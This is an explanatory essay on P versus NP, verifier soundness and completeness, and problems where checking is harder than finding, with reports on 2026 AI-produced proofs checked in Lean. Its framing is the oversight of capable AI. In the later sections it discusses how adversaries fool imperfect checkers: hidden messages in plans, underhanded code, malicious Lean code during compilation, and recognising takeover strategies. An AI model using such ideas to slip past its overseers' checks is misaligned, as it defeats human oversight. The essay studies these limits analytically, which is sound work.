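# P versus NP and imperfect checkers: when checking an answer is easier than finding one

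## Finding and checking: what P versus NP says

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Its central open question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly find a solution to every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A sudoku may take an evening to fill in, but a finished one takes only a minute or two to check. Solutions also seem easier to check than to find in scheduling, chip layout, route planning and much of logic. Most researchers suspect that this difference is real, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has proved it.

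People who work on the oversight of AI systems often rely on the same idea. If judging an answer is easier than producing one, then a person, or a weaker and more trusted model, could supervise a system that is better at the job than they are. Broadly, a checker is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as a program, a test suite, a model or a person. But the mathematics of P versus NP assumes a checker that is fast and never accepts a wrong answer. Most real checkers fall short of that, and it is hard to see how much this matters without the exact definitions.

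### The two classes

Complexity theorists mostly study *decision problems*, which are yes-or-no questions. An example is "Does this road map have a route that visits every town exactly once?" The input is a string of symbols x (here, a description of the map), |x| is its length, and L is the set of all inputs for which the answer is yes.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if some fixed polynomial, such as 5n² or n³ + 40n, bounds its number of steps on every input of length n. P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly on every input. This is a crude definition of "fast", but it reflects a large difference in how running times grow. If an algorithm takes n³ steps, doubling the length of the input multiplies the running time by eight. If it takes 2^n steps, adding a single symbol doubles the running time, so a computer twice as fast can handle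 inputs only one symbol longer in the same time.

The definition of NP has a checker built into it. A problem L is in NP when there are a polynomial q and a polynomial-time algorithm V such that, for every input x:

> x is in L exactly when there is some string w, of length at most q(|x|), for which V(x, w) accepts.

V is the *verifier* and w is the *witness*. For the road map, w is a list of towns in order, and V confirms that each town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next. The limit on the length of w is there so that V has time to read it. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", and not, as people sometimes guess, for "not polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can simply work out the answer by itself and ignore w.)

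The words "exactly when" pack in two guarantees:

- *Completeness*: if the true answer is yes, at least one witness makes V accept.
- *Soundness*: if the true answer is no, V rejects every string w whatsoever.

Completeness is the weaker of the two. It guarantees that a witness exists, but not that anyone can find it. Soundness covers every possible string, including one chosen to deceive. Even someone with unlimited computing power who has read V's source code can't get V to accept a false claim, because no string would work. We can therefore rely on V's answer without trusting the sender or knowing how they found the witness, even if the sender has far more computing power than V. A checker like this would be useful to anyone hoping to supervise a very capable AI system.

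It is also easy to end up with a checker that resembles V but lacks this property. A checker that has rejected every wrong answer honest people have submitted may still accept some other wrong answer, and someone who searches hard enough for an answer it accepts may find that one.

### A formula with four variables

The standard example of an NP problem is *3-SAT*. The input is a logical formula built from variables that are each true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true at once. Here is one with four variables and eight clauses (∨ is "or", ∧ is "and", ¬ is "not"):

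> (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

Suppose someone proposes setting x₁, x₂ and x₄ to true and x₃ to false. Checking this is routine. The first, fifth, sixth and eighth clauses hold because x₁ is true, the second and seventh because x₂ is true, the third because x₄ is true, and the fourth because x₃ is false. All eight clauses hold, so the formula is satisfiable and the assignment is a witness.

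Now suppose nobody had proposed an assignment to check. Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments. Each clause rules out the two that make all three of its parts false, and together the eight clauses rule out fifteen. Somebody who starts from "all false" and counts upwards in binary reaches the one that works on the fourteenth try.

Fourteen tries take little time, but n variables allow 2^n assignments, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 variables. A machine that tested a billion assignments a second would need about forty trillion years to try them all, while checking one proposed assignment still takes three lookups per clause. Some methods are faster than trying every assignment, but up to the autumn of 2026, every method with a proven bound on its running time for all 3-SAT formulas took exponential time.

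The same formula illustrates soundness. Adding a ninth clause, (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄), rules out the last satisfying assignment. The formula is now unsatisfiable, so the verifier rejects all sixteen possible assignments. Rejecting one of them proves very little, because a proof of unsatisfiability has to rule out all sixteen. For large formulas, nobody knows a short certificate that always does this, and problems of this kind may lie outside NP.

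### Why one problem can stand for all of them

3-SAT is central to P versus NP because satisfiability is *NP-complete*, as Stephen Cook proved in 1971 and Leonid Levin proved independently, publishing in 1973. This means that satisfiability belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time translation turns any question from any other NP problem into a question about whether some formula is satisfiable.

The proof starts with any NP problem and its verifier V. It represents V's run on (x, w) as a table, with one row per time step showing the machine's whole memory at that step. Each entry depends only on a few neighbouring entries in the row above, so a small group of clauses can express that dependence. Further clauses fix x in the first row and "accept" in the last, but leave the bits of w free. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when some w makes V accept. Since V runs in polynomial time,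 the table, and therefore the formula, has polynomial size.

In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, including packing and graph colouring, are NP-complete as well, and others have since added thousands. A fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

So far we have discussed yes-or-no answers, but people usually want the solution itself. For satisfiability the difference hardly matters. Suppose someone has an *oracle*, a box that determines in one step whether a formula is satisfiable but gives no other information. They enter the eight-clause formula, and the answer is yes. They then fix x₁ to true and ask whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. It is, so they keep x₁ true. They fix x₂ to true, and the answer is yes again. When they fix x₃ to true, the answer is no, so they set x₃ to false. They then fix x₄ to true, and the answer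 is yes. They now have the full assignment after five questions, and a formula with n variables takes n + 1. This *search-to-decision reduction* is why one can fairly read P versus NP as a question about finding solutions.

The reduction also shows which of the box's mistakes can be detected. Whenever the box wrongly answers yes, the procedure ends in an assignment that fails the check, which reveals the mistake. But a wrong no at the start goes undetected because the procedure produces no assignment to check.

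### What the conjecture covers

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm answers satisfiability correctly on every formula, a weaker claim than people tend to assume.

P ≠ NP is a claim about the worst case. It would be true even if the only hard formulas were a family that nobody meets in practice. Programs called SAT solvers handle enormous industrial formulas every day. In an interview that Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* reproduces, the MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams calls satisfiability an "engine for verification" and says people solve it all the time, and fairly well, even though the worst case remains out of reach. Whether hard problems, if they exist, are hard often or only rarely is a separate research question, which Quanta Magazine counts among the central ones in the field.

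The conjecture also doesn't have much to do with actual running times. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but needs a googol of them on an input of length 10, while an exponential algorithm that takes 1.0001^n steps finishes after about 22,000 on an input of length 100,000. Natural algorithms rarely have running times like these, but the definitions allow them.

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow distinguishes the formal statement P = NP from its informal reading, that whatever we can verify efficiently we can also compute efficiently. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the good consequences that P = NP would have, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. He calls this "Optiland". If he is right, finding answers has become much easier in practice for a great many problems, which is consistent with P ≠ NP.

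A different limit matters most for the argument about overseeing AI. P ≠ NP is a claim about how hard it is to find answers. Easy checking is part of the definition of NP, so a problem must already meet that condition before the question arises. To use the asymmetry for a new task, such as reviewing a legal brief or a large change to a codebase, one first has to produce V, a fast algorithm that accepts at least one argument for every true claim and rejects every argument for a false one. A proof of P ≠ NP would not help produce that algorithm.

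Such a proof looks very hard to get. Fortnow illustrates the trouble with a deliberately silly algorithm for the clique problem, which asks whether a network has k members who are all directly linked to each other. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of the network's matrix and answers yes if two of them, at positions given by prime numbers, differ by more than 1/k. Of course it doesn't work. But a proof of P ≠ NP has to exclude this procedure and infinitely many others that do nothing resembling a search, and researchers know no general way to analyse an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm except by running it. (A commenter on the post objects that the proof that no program solves the halting problem also defeats infinitely many algorithms, and it is short. Another replies that the time limit is what makes the difference.)

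Wrong proofs tend to fail at this point. The journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a claimed proof of P ≠ NP, and Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that it relies on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. If they are right, the journal's reviewers were an imperfect checker, because they accepted an incorrect proof.

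### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P versus NP was still open in the latest reports, from the last week of November 2026. But AI models may have settled two related conjectures that autumn, and those results are easy to confuse with a solution to P versus NP itself.

One of them is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some constant α > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(αn) steps. ETH implies P ≠ NP but is a stronger claim, because it requires the solving time to grow exponentially, whereas P ≠ NP requires only that it outgrow every polynomial. Hundreds of papers assume ETH to show that other problems are hard.

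On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had refuted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's paper describes a subexponential-time, polynomial-memory algorithm that counts exactly how many assignments satisfy a formula whose clauses have a fixed width. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as telling whether there are any, so the algorithm would also decide 3-SAT.

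The running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*). The divisor √log n eventually exceeds any constant, which is enough to refute ETH, but it grows very slowly. At a million variables it is about 3.7, so if one ignores the constants that "roughly" may hide, the algorithm takes around 10^117,000 steps, against 10^301,000 for trying every assignment. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result leaves P versus NP open. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP could still hold if ETH is false. Checking a satisfying assignment still takes far less time than any proven method of finding one, though the gap would be smaller than most of the field had believed.

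Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports OpenAI's statement that its model found the proof on 16 October and that it verified the proof the next day in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the version confirmed in Lean has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but still refutes ETH. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to organise an independent review with Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public. The three wrote that their participation should not be taken as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all of its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. The review was only getting started at the end of October. On 1 November, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) were already considering the consequences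 in a *Computational Complexity* post that openly assumes the proofs are correct.

Impagliazzo was the least cheerful of the three. In an AFP interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he said that the same researchers used to do both the glamorous work of solving problems and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the solutions. He now expects AI to do most of the solving and leave the rest to people, at least for a year or so.

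### VP versus VNP

The other result is about algebra. In 1979 Leslie Valiant posed a version of P versus NP in which the objects are polynomials and the only machines are *arithmetic circuits*, which can only add and multiply. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that small circuits can compute. VNP contains VP, and a polynomial in VNP is the sum of an easily computed expression over *all* the 0/1 strings w, whereas the answer to an NP problem depends on whether *some* w works.

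The determinant and the permanent of a matrix have almost identical formulas but appear to differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. For a 2×2 matrix, the determinant is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of a huge number of products, more than six billion for a 13×13 matrix. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant quickly without working through that sum. Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, amounts to the claim that no such shortcut exists for the permanent.

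Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic version of P ≠ NP, on 23 November 2026, about six hours apart. Anthropic's paper credits its model Claude as the author, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the paper on P versus NP and the algebraic version: "we resolve the latter problem, but not the former." The proofs show that additions and multiplications are not enough, but an ordinary program can also look at individual bits, compare them and branch, so many other kinds of algorithm are not ruled out. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that a strong form of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP over the complex numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has shown the converse, which would be needed to derive P ≠ NP from the new result in this way.

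If the proofs hold, they are an enormous jump. As recently as August, Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Quantum’ Category* singled out as especially exciting a proof that circuits for the n×n permanent need on the order of n² log log n operations, which is barely more than n². The November papers claim a bound above every polynomial. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written proof checkers have confirmed Anthropic's formal version, but it found no documented review by human mathematicians. Anthropic's repository carried the warning that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." The checkers confirmed that the formal statements follow from the stated assumptions. Somebody still has to confirm that those statements are the ones in the paper, and the formal version runs to some 73,000 lines of Lean, according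 to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*.

Experts disagree about how close these results bring a proof of P ≠ NP. In June Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines, and he listed algebraic geometry among the approaches that had stalled far short of the goal. By late November, Root.cz reports, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford, cited in РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, says the new results may bring researchers closer, but the last stretch will probably need new approaches. Fortnow made his forecast before the autumn's results, and a correct proof of VP ≠ VNP would weaken part of his case, since it would rule out infinitely many possible circuits at once. It would not affect his argument about ordinary programs, which can do much more than add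 and multiply.

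## Tasks where checking is as hard as finding, or harder

Checking is easy for every problem in NP by definition, so P versus NP doesn't show that checking is easier than finding in general, although people often read it that way. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in a post called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the accurate lesson is that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation." Even that slightly overstates the case, because NP contains all of P, where finding the answer is fast too.

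Many natural problems seem to lie outside NP, and for some of them checking an answer takes as long as finding one, or far longer. The checkers in the following examples never make a mistake, but they are slow.

### Claims that nothing works

The ninth clause made the formula above unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is the standard example of a problem in *coNP*, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses. One satisfying assignment refutes the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable, but confirming the claim takes an argument that covers every assignment.

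*Resolution* is a simple way to write such an argument. From two clauses that disagree about one variable, such as (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), one may conclude (A ∨ B), because x can't make both clauses true. Repeating this step until it produces the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies, proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. Each step is easy to check, but a proof may need a great many of them. In 1985 Armin Haken studied formulas that encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing, and proved that their shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with n. Stronger proof systems have short proofs for these formulas. It is an open question whether any system has short proofs for *every* unsatisfiable formula, which is equivalent to asking whether NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists expect that none does, which would also imply P ≠ NP.

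A proof that no solution exists can be far larger than a solution. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for n = 7,824, and a colouring that proves it fits in a kilobyte. It is impossible for n = 7,825, and their proof took up about 200 terabytes, though a much shorter one may exist.

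Counts can also be hard to check. The original eight-clause formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, but confirming that it is the only one means ruling out the other fifteen assignments. A comment on another of Wentworth's posts, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gives counting satisfying assignments as an example of a precisely defined problem that almost certainly isn't in NP.

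Many claims about safety are also claims that something doesn't exist. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden message. Having the plan doesn't make this easy, even if there is no message.

### The shortest tour

Suppose a delivery company wants a round trip through 20 towns. "There is a tour shorter than 900 km" is an NP claim. The witness is a tour, which anyone can check by adding up the lengths of its legs.

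"This tour is the shortest" is a coNP claim. A shorter tour would refute it at once, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours, and the proposed one doesn't show how long the others are. Deciding whether a given tour is the shortest is as hard as any problem in coNP. So if P ≠ NP, the conjecture people cite for the ease of checking, then no fast algorithm can check this claim.

In 2004 Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 85,900 points, taken from a chip-design problem, using a program that searches for short tours but doesn't prove that any tour is the shortest. David Applegate and colleagues then needed about 136 years of processor time to prove that no shorter tour exists.

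Some claims about all possible alternatives do have short certificates. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, by John D. Cook (2024), gives prime numbers and linear programming as examples. (He is not the Cook who proved that satisfiability is NP-complete.) Linear programming means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. For example, a workshop might want to make as many items as possible, counting x chairs and y tables, when labour limits it to x + 2y ≤ 4 and timber to 2x + y ≤ 5. Two chairs and one table satisfy both limits and give a total of 3. No plan does better, because adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, and so x + y ≤ 3. Every linear program with an optimum has a certificate of this type. Nobody has found an equally short one that works for all tours.

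A company can easily check whether a tour is below 900 km, but not whether it is the shortest possible.

### The best move in chess

Checking a claim that a chess move wins for White is harder still. The claim means that however Black replies, at this turn and every later one, White can respond in a way that eventually forces mate. A witness would have to be a complete strategy, with a response to every possible reply. If Black has 30 replies at each turn, a strategy that runs for ten turns covers about 590 trillion lines of play. Refuting the claim takes a complete strategy for Black, so neither a yes nor a no has an obvious short witness.

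Theorists make the question precise by studying *generalised chess*, played on an n × n board with correspondingly more pieces. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

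No fast checker exists for winning moves either. If one did, running it on every legal move would quickly show whether White has a winning move, because the number of legal moves grows only polynomially with the size of the board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem rules that out. Confirming one move is therefore as hard as solving the game, up to a polynomial factor.

This argument assumes that the checker sees only the position and the move. Nobody has proved that a short written argument couldn't help, though hardly anyone expects it to. (A checker who can question the solver back and forth can get further than one who only reads, and interactive proofs build on this.)

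If the rules cap the game at a polynomial number of moves, the problem falls into PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking still seems hard there. The commenter who gave the hidden-message example suggests that PSPACE is also the better comparison for deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world, presumably because the answer depends on what everyone could do next.

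### What a program will do

For some questions about programs, no checker works, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts or runs forever. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so H would be wrong about D in both cases.

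In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. One such property is "correctly adds any two numbers". For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q, discards the result, and then adds its two inputs. The new program adds correctly exactly when Q halts. A perfect checker for this property would therefore solve the halting problem, so there can't be one. The same construction works for properties like "never leaks a password".

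Alfonseca and colleagues argue from computability theory that complete safety would require solving the halting problem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, agrees that no procedure can predict the consequences of running every possible piece of code. But people routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and they can write code that is easier to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, and the response points out that engineers could in principle build it not to.

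A time limit also makes the halting problem solvable, though solving it may still take too long. Running a program for T steps shows whether it halts within T steps. But T = 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write, and no general method is much faster than running the program.

### Samples from a quantum circuit

Quantum computers can quickly produce some outputs that are slow to check by any known method. A *random quantum circuit* is a sequence of randomly chosen operations on n quantum bits, or qubits. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a string of n zeros and ones. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the probabilities that the circuit determines.

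No single string is right or wrong, so a checker has to judge a whole batch. The usual method takes each string x that the device produced, calculates the probability p(x) that a perfect device would produce it, and computes

> score = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x) over the batch) − 1.

A perfect device scores about 1, and a device that tosses fair coins scores about 0. Calculating p(x) is hard because every known classical method takes exponential time for general circuits. In Google's 2019 experiment with 53 qubits, the device produced a million strings in about 200 seconds. Storing the circuit's quantum state on an ordinary computer would take 2⁵³ numbers, or about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each. Google's researchers couldn't compute the score for their hardest circuits, so they estimated it from smaller and simplified ones.

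Other groups have since found ways to simulate those circuits with much less computation, but the computation the known methods need still grows exponentially with circuit size. A good score doesn't prove that the device samples correctly. Dominik Hangleiter and colleagues showed in 2019 that a checker that has only the samples may need exponentially many of them to be sure, even with unlimited computing power.

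This comparison involves two different machines. Both producing and checking the samples would be hard for an ordinary computer. But people who supervise a system more capable than their own tools face the same mismatch.

### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth gives the example of the property "this program halts". Finding a program with this property is trivial, since one can write a program that prints "hello" and stops. But Turing proved that no algorithm can check the property for an arbitrary program.

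Many commenters on the post think this comparison is unfair, because the producer picks one convenient program while the checker has to handle all of them. A supervisor only has to judge the instance at hand, which is easy for a program with no loops or recursive calls. One commenter points out that halting is trivially computable for any single program, since either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer. Halting is uncomputable only when one checker has to cover every program.

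Another reply is that the checker can ask for a different program. Suppose you ask someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. They can easily make one twelve inches tall. If they bring you one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you will need very precise instruments to check it, but you can instead ask them to make it taller. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, you can ask for a different one.

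A more technical comment defends the complexity theory by pointing out that a decision problem belongs to NP if *some* system of witnesses works for it. With a free choice of system, checking never has to be harder than finding, because the verifier can ignore the witness and run the solver's algorithm itself. The halting example removes that choice by giving the verifier only a program, with no explanation attached. Several commenters would therefore require the producer to supply a proof that the program halts, and would reject any proof that takes too long to check.

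I think these replies are right about the mathematics, but sending things back has a price.

A supervisor who accepts only work that is clear enough to check keeps soundness by giving up completeness. A checker that accepts only programs without loops never accepts a program that runs forever, but it also rejects most useful software. Whether this policy works for a task depends on how much of the useful work is clear enough to accept. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes the same imbalance from the producer's side, where a programmer can stick to code they understand but a reviewer has to deal with whatever arrives.

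The reply in the thread is that the example is really about adversaries. Checking becomes hard when the checker must work for every input, because an opponent can then choose the input. A person can ask for another program when one looks doubtful, but that doesn't help with a bad program that looks fine. An opponent would search for a program that fools both the person and their tools.

Defenders of easy checking answered that a second party could expose the trick. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone points it out, if necessary by carrying out the attack. One defender had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Opponents argued that counterexamples would mostly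 go unnoticed even if they were common, so their apparent absence is weak evidence. Another participant asked how confirming one flaw after another could ever show that none are left.

That last question returns to the difference between NP and coNP. The claim "this code has a flaw" has a short witness, while "this code has no flaw" generally doesn't. A helper who reports a flaw makes the first claim easy to check, but believing the second still requires trusting that the helper would have found and reported any flaw. A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, so an adversary gains something only where the judgement "this is obviously fine" can be wrong.

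### Puzzles whose makers know the answer

One commenter offers a better example than halting. A *semiprime* is the product of two primes. For example, multiplying the primes 6,841 and 7,919 gives the semiprime 54,173,879. Someone given only the product has no known general way to confirm that it is a semiprime without factoring it. A laptop can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but no publicly known method can factor the product in a reasonable time on existing computers.

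The maker has an advantage because they chose the factors before they made the number. Those factors are a witness, and anyone who receives them can check the claim quickly. As another comment notes, this holds for any fast procedure that makes random choices. If the procedure used N random bits, a checker without them may have to try 2^N possibilities, but a checker who has them can rerun the procedure. The claim "this came out of that procedure" is therefore in NP, but it is hard to check because the maker has kept the witness.

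Cryptographers call a function *one-way* if it is easy to compute and hard to reverse in this sense. More exactly, f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every randomised polynomial-time algorithm A and every constant c,

> Pr[ A(f(x)) is some x′ with f(x′) = f(x) ] < 1/nᶜ

for all sufficiently large n, where x is a random string of n bits. (A also receives n.) Multiplying two large random primes is the best-known candidate.

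P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case, while a one-way function requires *average-case hardness*, meaning that inputs generated at random by some practical procedure are usually hard. It also requires that whoever generates the input knows the answer. If P = NP, one-way functions can't exist, because finding x′ is an NP search problem. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies they exist.

3-SAT shows why it is difficult to make a problem that is hard and has a known answer. One can make a satisfiable formula with a known answer by picking a secret assignment and then adding random clauses that it satisfies. Each clause has eight possible patterns of negation, and the secret assignment rules out only the one that makes all three parts false. Among the other seven, any given part is true in four and false in three. With enough clauses, someone can therefore recover the secret assignment by counting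 whether each variable appears more often plain or negated, so the formula isn't hard to solve.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds. He described them through a contest between the young Carl Friedrich Gauss and a teacher who wants to embarrass him with a problem he can't solve, but who must be able to show the class the answer.

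- *Algorithmica*: P = NP, or something close enough in practice. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check.
- *Heuristica*: NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Hard problems exist, but the teacher has to work about as long to find one as Gauss does to solve it.
- *Pessiland*: some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions. The teacher can easily set a problem that defeats Gauss, but doesn't know the answer either.
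- *Minicrypt*: one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, does not. The teacher can set a hard problem and reveal its answer.
- *Cryptomania*: public-key cryptography exists as well. The teacher can agree on a secret with the rest of the class while Gauss listens, and he still can't work it out.

Most cryptographers work on the assumption that we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave the last four worlds open. The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't rule out any of those four either, because their definitions concern polynomial time and the new algorithm is slower than that.

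The most direct way to measure how good a checker is is to give it hard problems whose answers somebody already knows. In Minicrypt, a fast procedure can produce as many of these problems as the tester likes. No such procedure exists in Pessiland, so the tester would have to solve the hard problems first.

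## Proof assistants: close to a perfect checker

Human referees struggle with very long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales wanted more certainty, so in January 2003 he announced a project to have a computer check every step. The project took until August 2014.

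A program that does this is called a *proof assistant*. Lean, which appeared earlier in connection with the claims about the Exponential Time Hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, is now the usual choice for proofs written by AI. It is very close to the verifier in the definition of NP.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, in roughly the way that programming languages have types for numbers and text, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

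> theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩

The brackets introduce A and B as arbitrary propositions. The part between the second colon and ":=" is the statement, "if A and B, then B and A". The rest is the proof, which logicians call a *term*. It takes a pair h and returns its halves in reverse order. To check it, Lean works out the type of each part. The right half of h proves B and the left half proves A, so the new pair proves "B and A", as the statement requires. If the author forgets to swap the halves, the pair proves "A and B", the types don't match, and Lean rejects the proof.

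Nobody writes long proofs this way. People and AI models use more convenient commands, such as "simplify this" or "try the standard methods", and a large program called the elaborator turns them into a term. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks the term. If a mistake in the elaborator produces a bad term, the kernel will reject it. Soundness therefore depends on the kernel, not on the elaborator or whoever wrote the proof.

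Checking a formal proof closely matches the definition of NP. In standard logical systems, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP problem, provided that the running time may grow with n. The proof is the witness, and the verifier checks it step by step. The problem is also NP-complete, so if P = NP and the algorithm were practical, computers could find proofs of any reasonable length. Kurt Gödel raised this possibility in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956, fifteen years before Cook's theorem.

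Without the limit on length, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a proof exists. Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof. So completeness fails, and Lean's rejection of a proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

Soundness is enough to make an unreliable source of proofs useful. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in ten thousand attempts. A referee would have to read thousands of plausible wrong proofs and would probably accept one eventually. A sound kernel rejects every wrong proof, so the failed attempts waste only computer time, and nobody has to understand the proof it accepts.

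### The Riemann hypothesis

A very large example from November 2026 involves the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. By his account the main work had started on 6 October, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end and that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate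 maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In particular, he admitted to a limited command of higher-rank automorphic forms, one of the areas the proof draws on. (Some reports put the proof at 250,000 pages. That figure was a joke, for which Alpöge apologised.)

Press accounts disagree about whether outsiders had confirmed that the Lean code states the right problem. The disagreement is mostly a matter of dates. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes the proof as not independently verified, but it covers the day of the announcement. One day later came a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative both endorsed the statement,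 which certifies "both the statement and the proof". It goes through four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed on 12 November for any claim of this kind:

1. *Is the formal statement correct?* Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file, which contains the bare proof.
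3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's official kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof.

The export matters because Lean is also a programming language, and a Lean file can run code while it compiles. In principle, malicious code could interfere with the check. The exported proof is only data, so it can't run anything.

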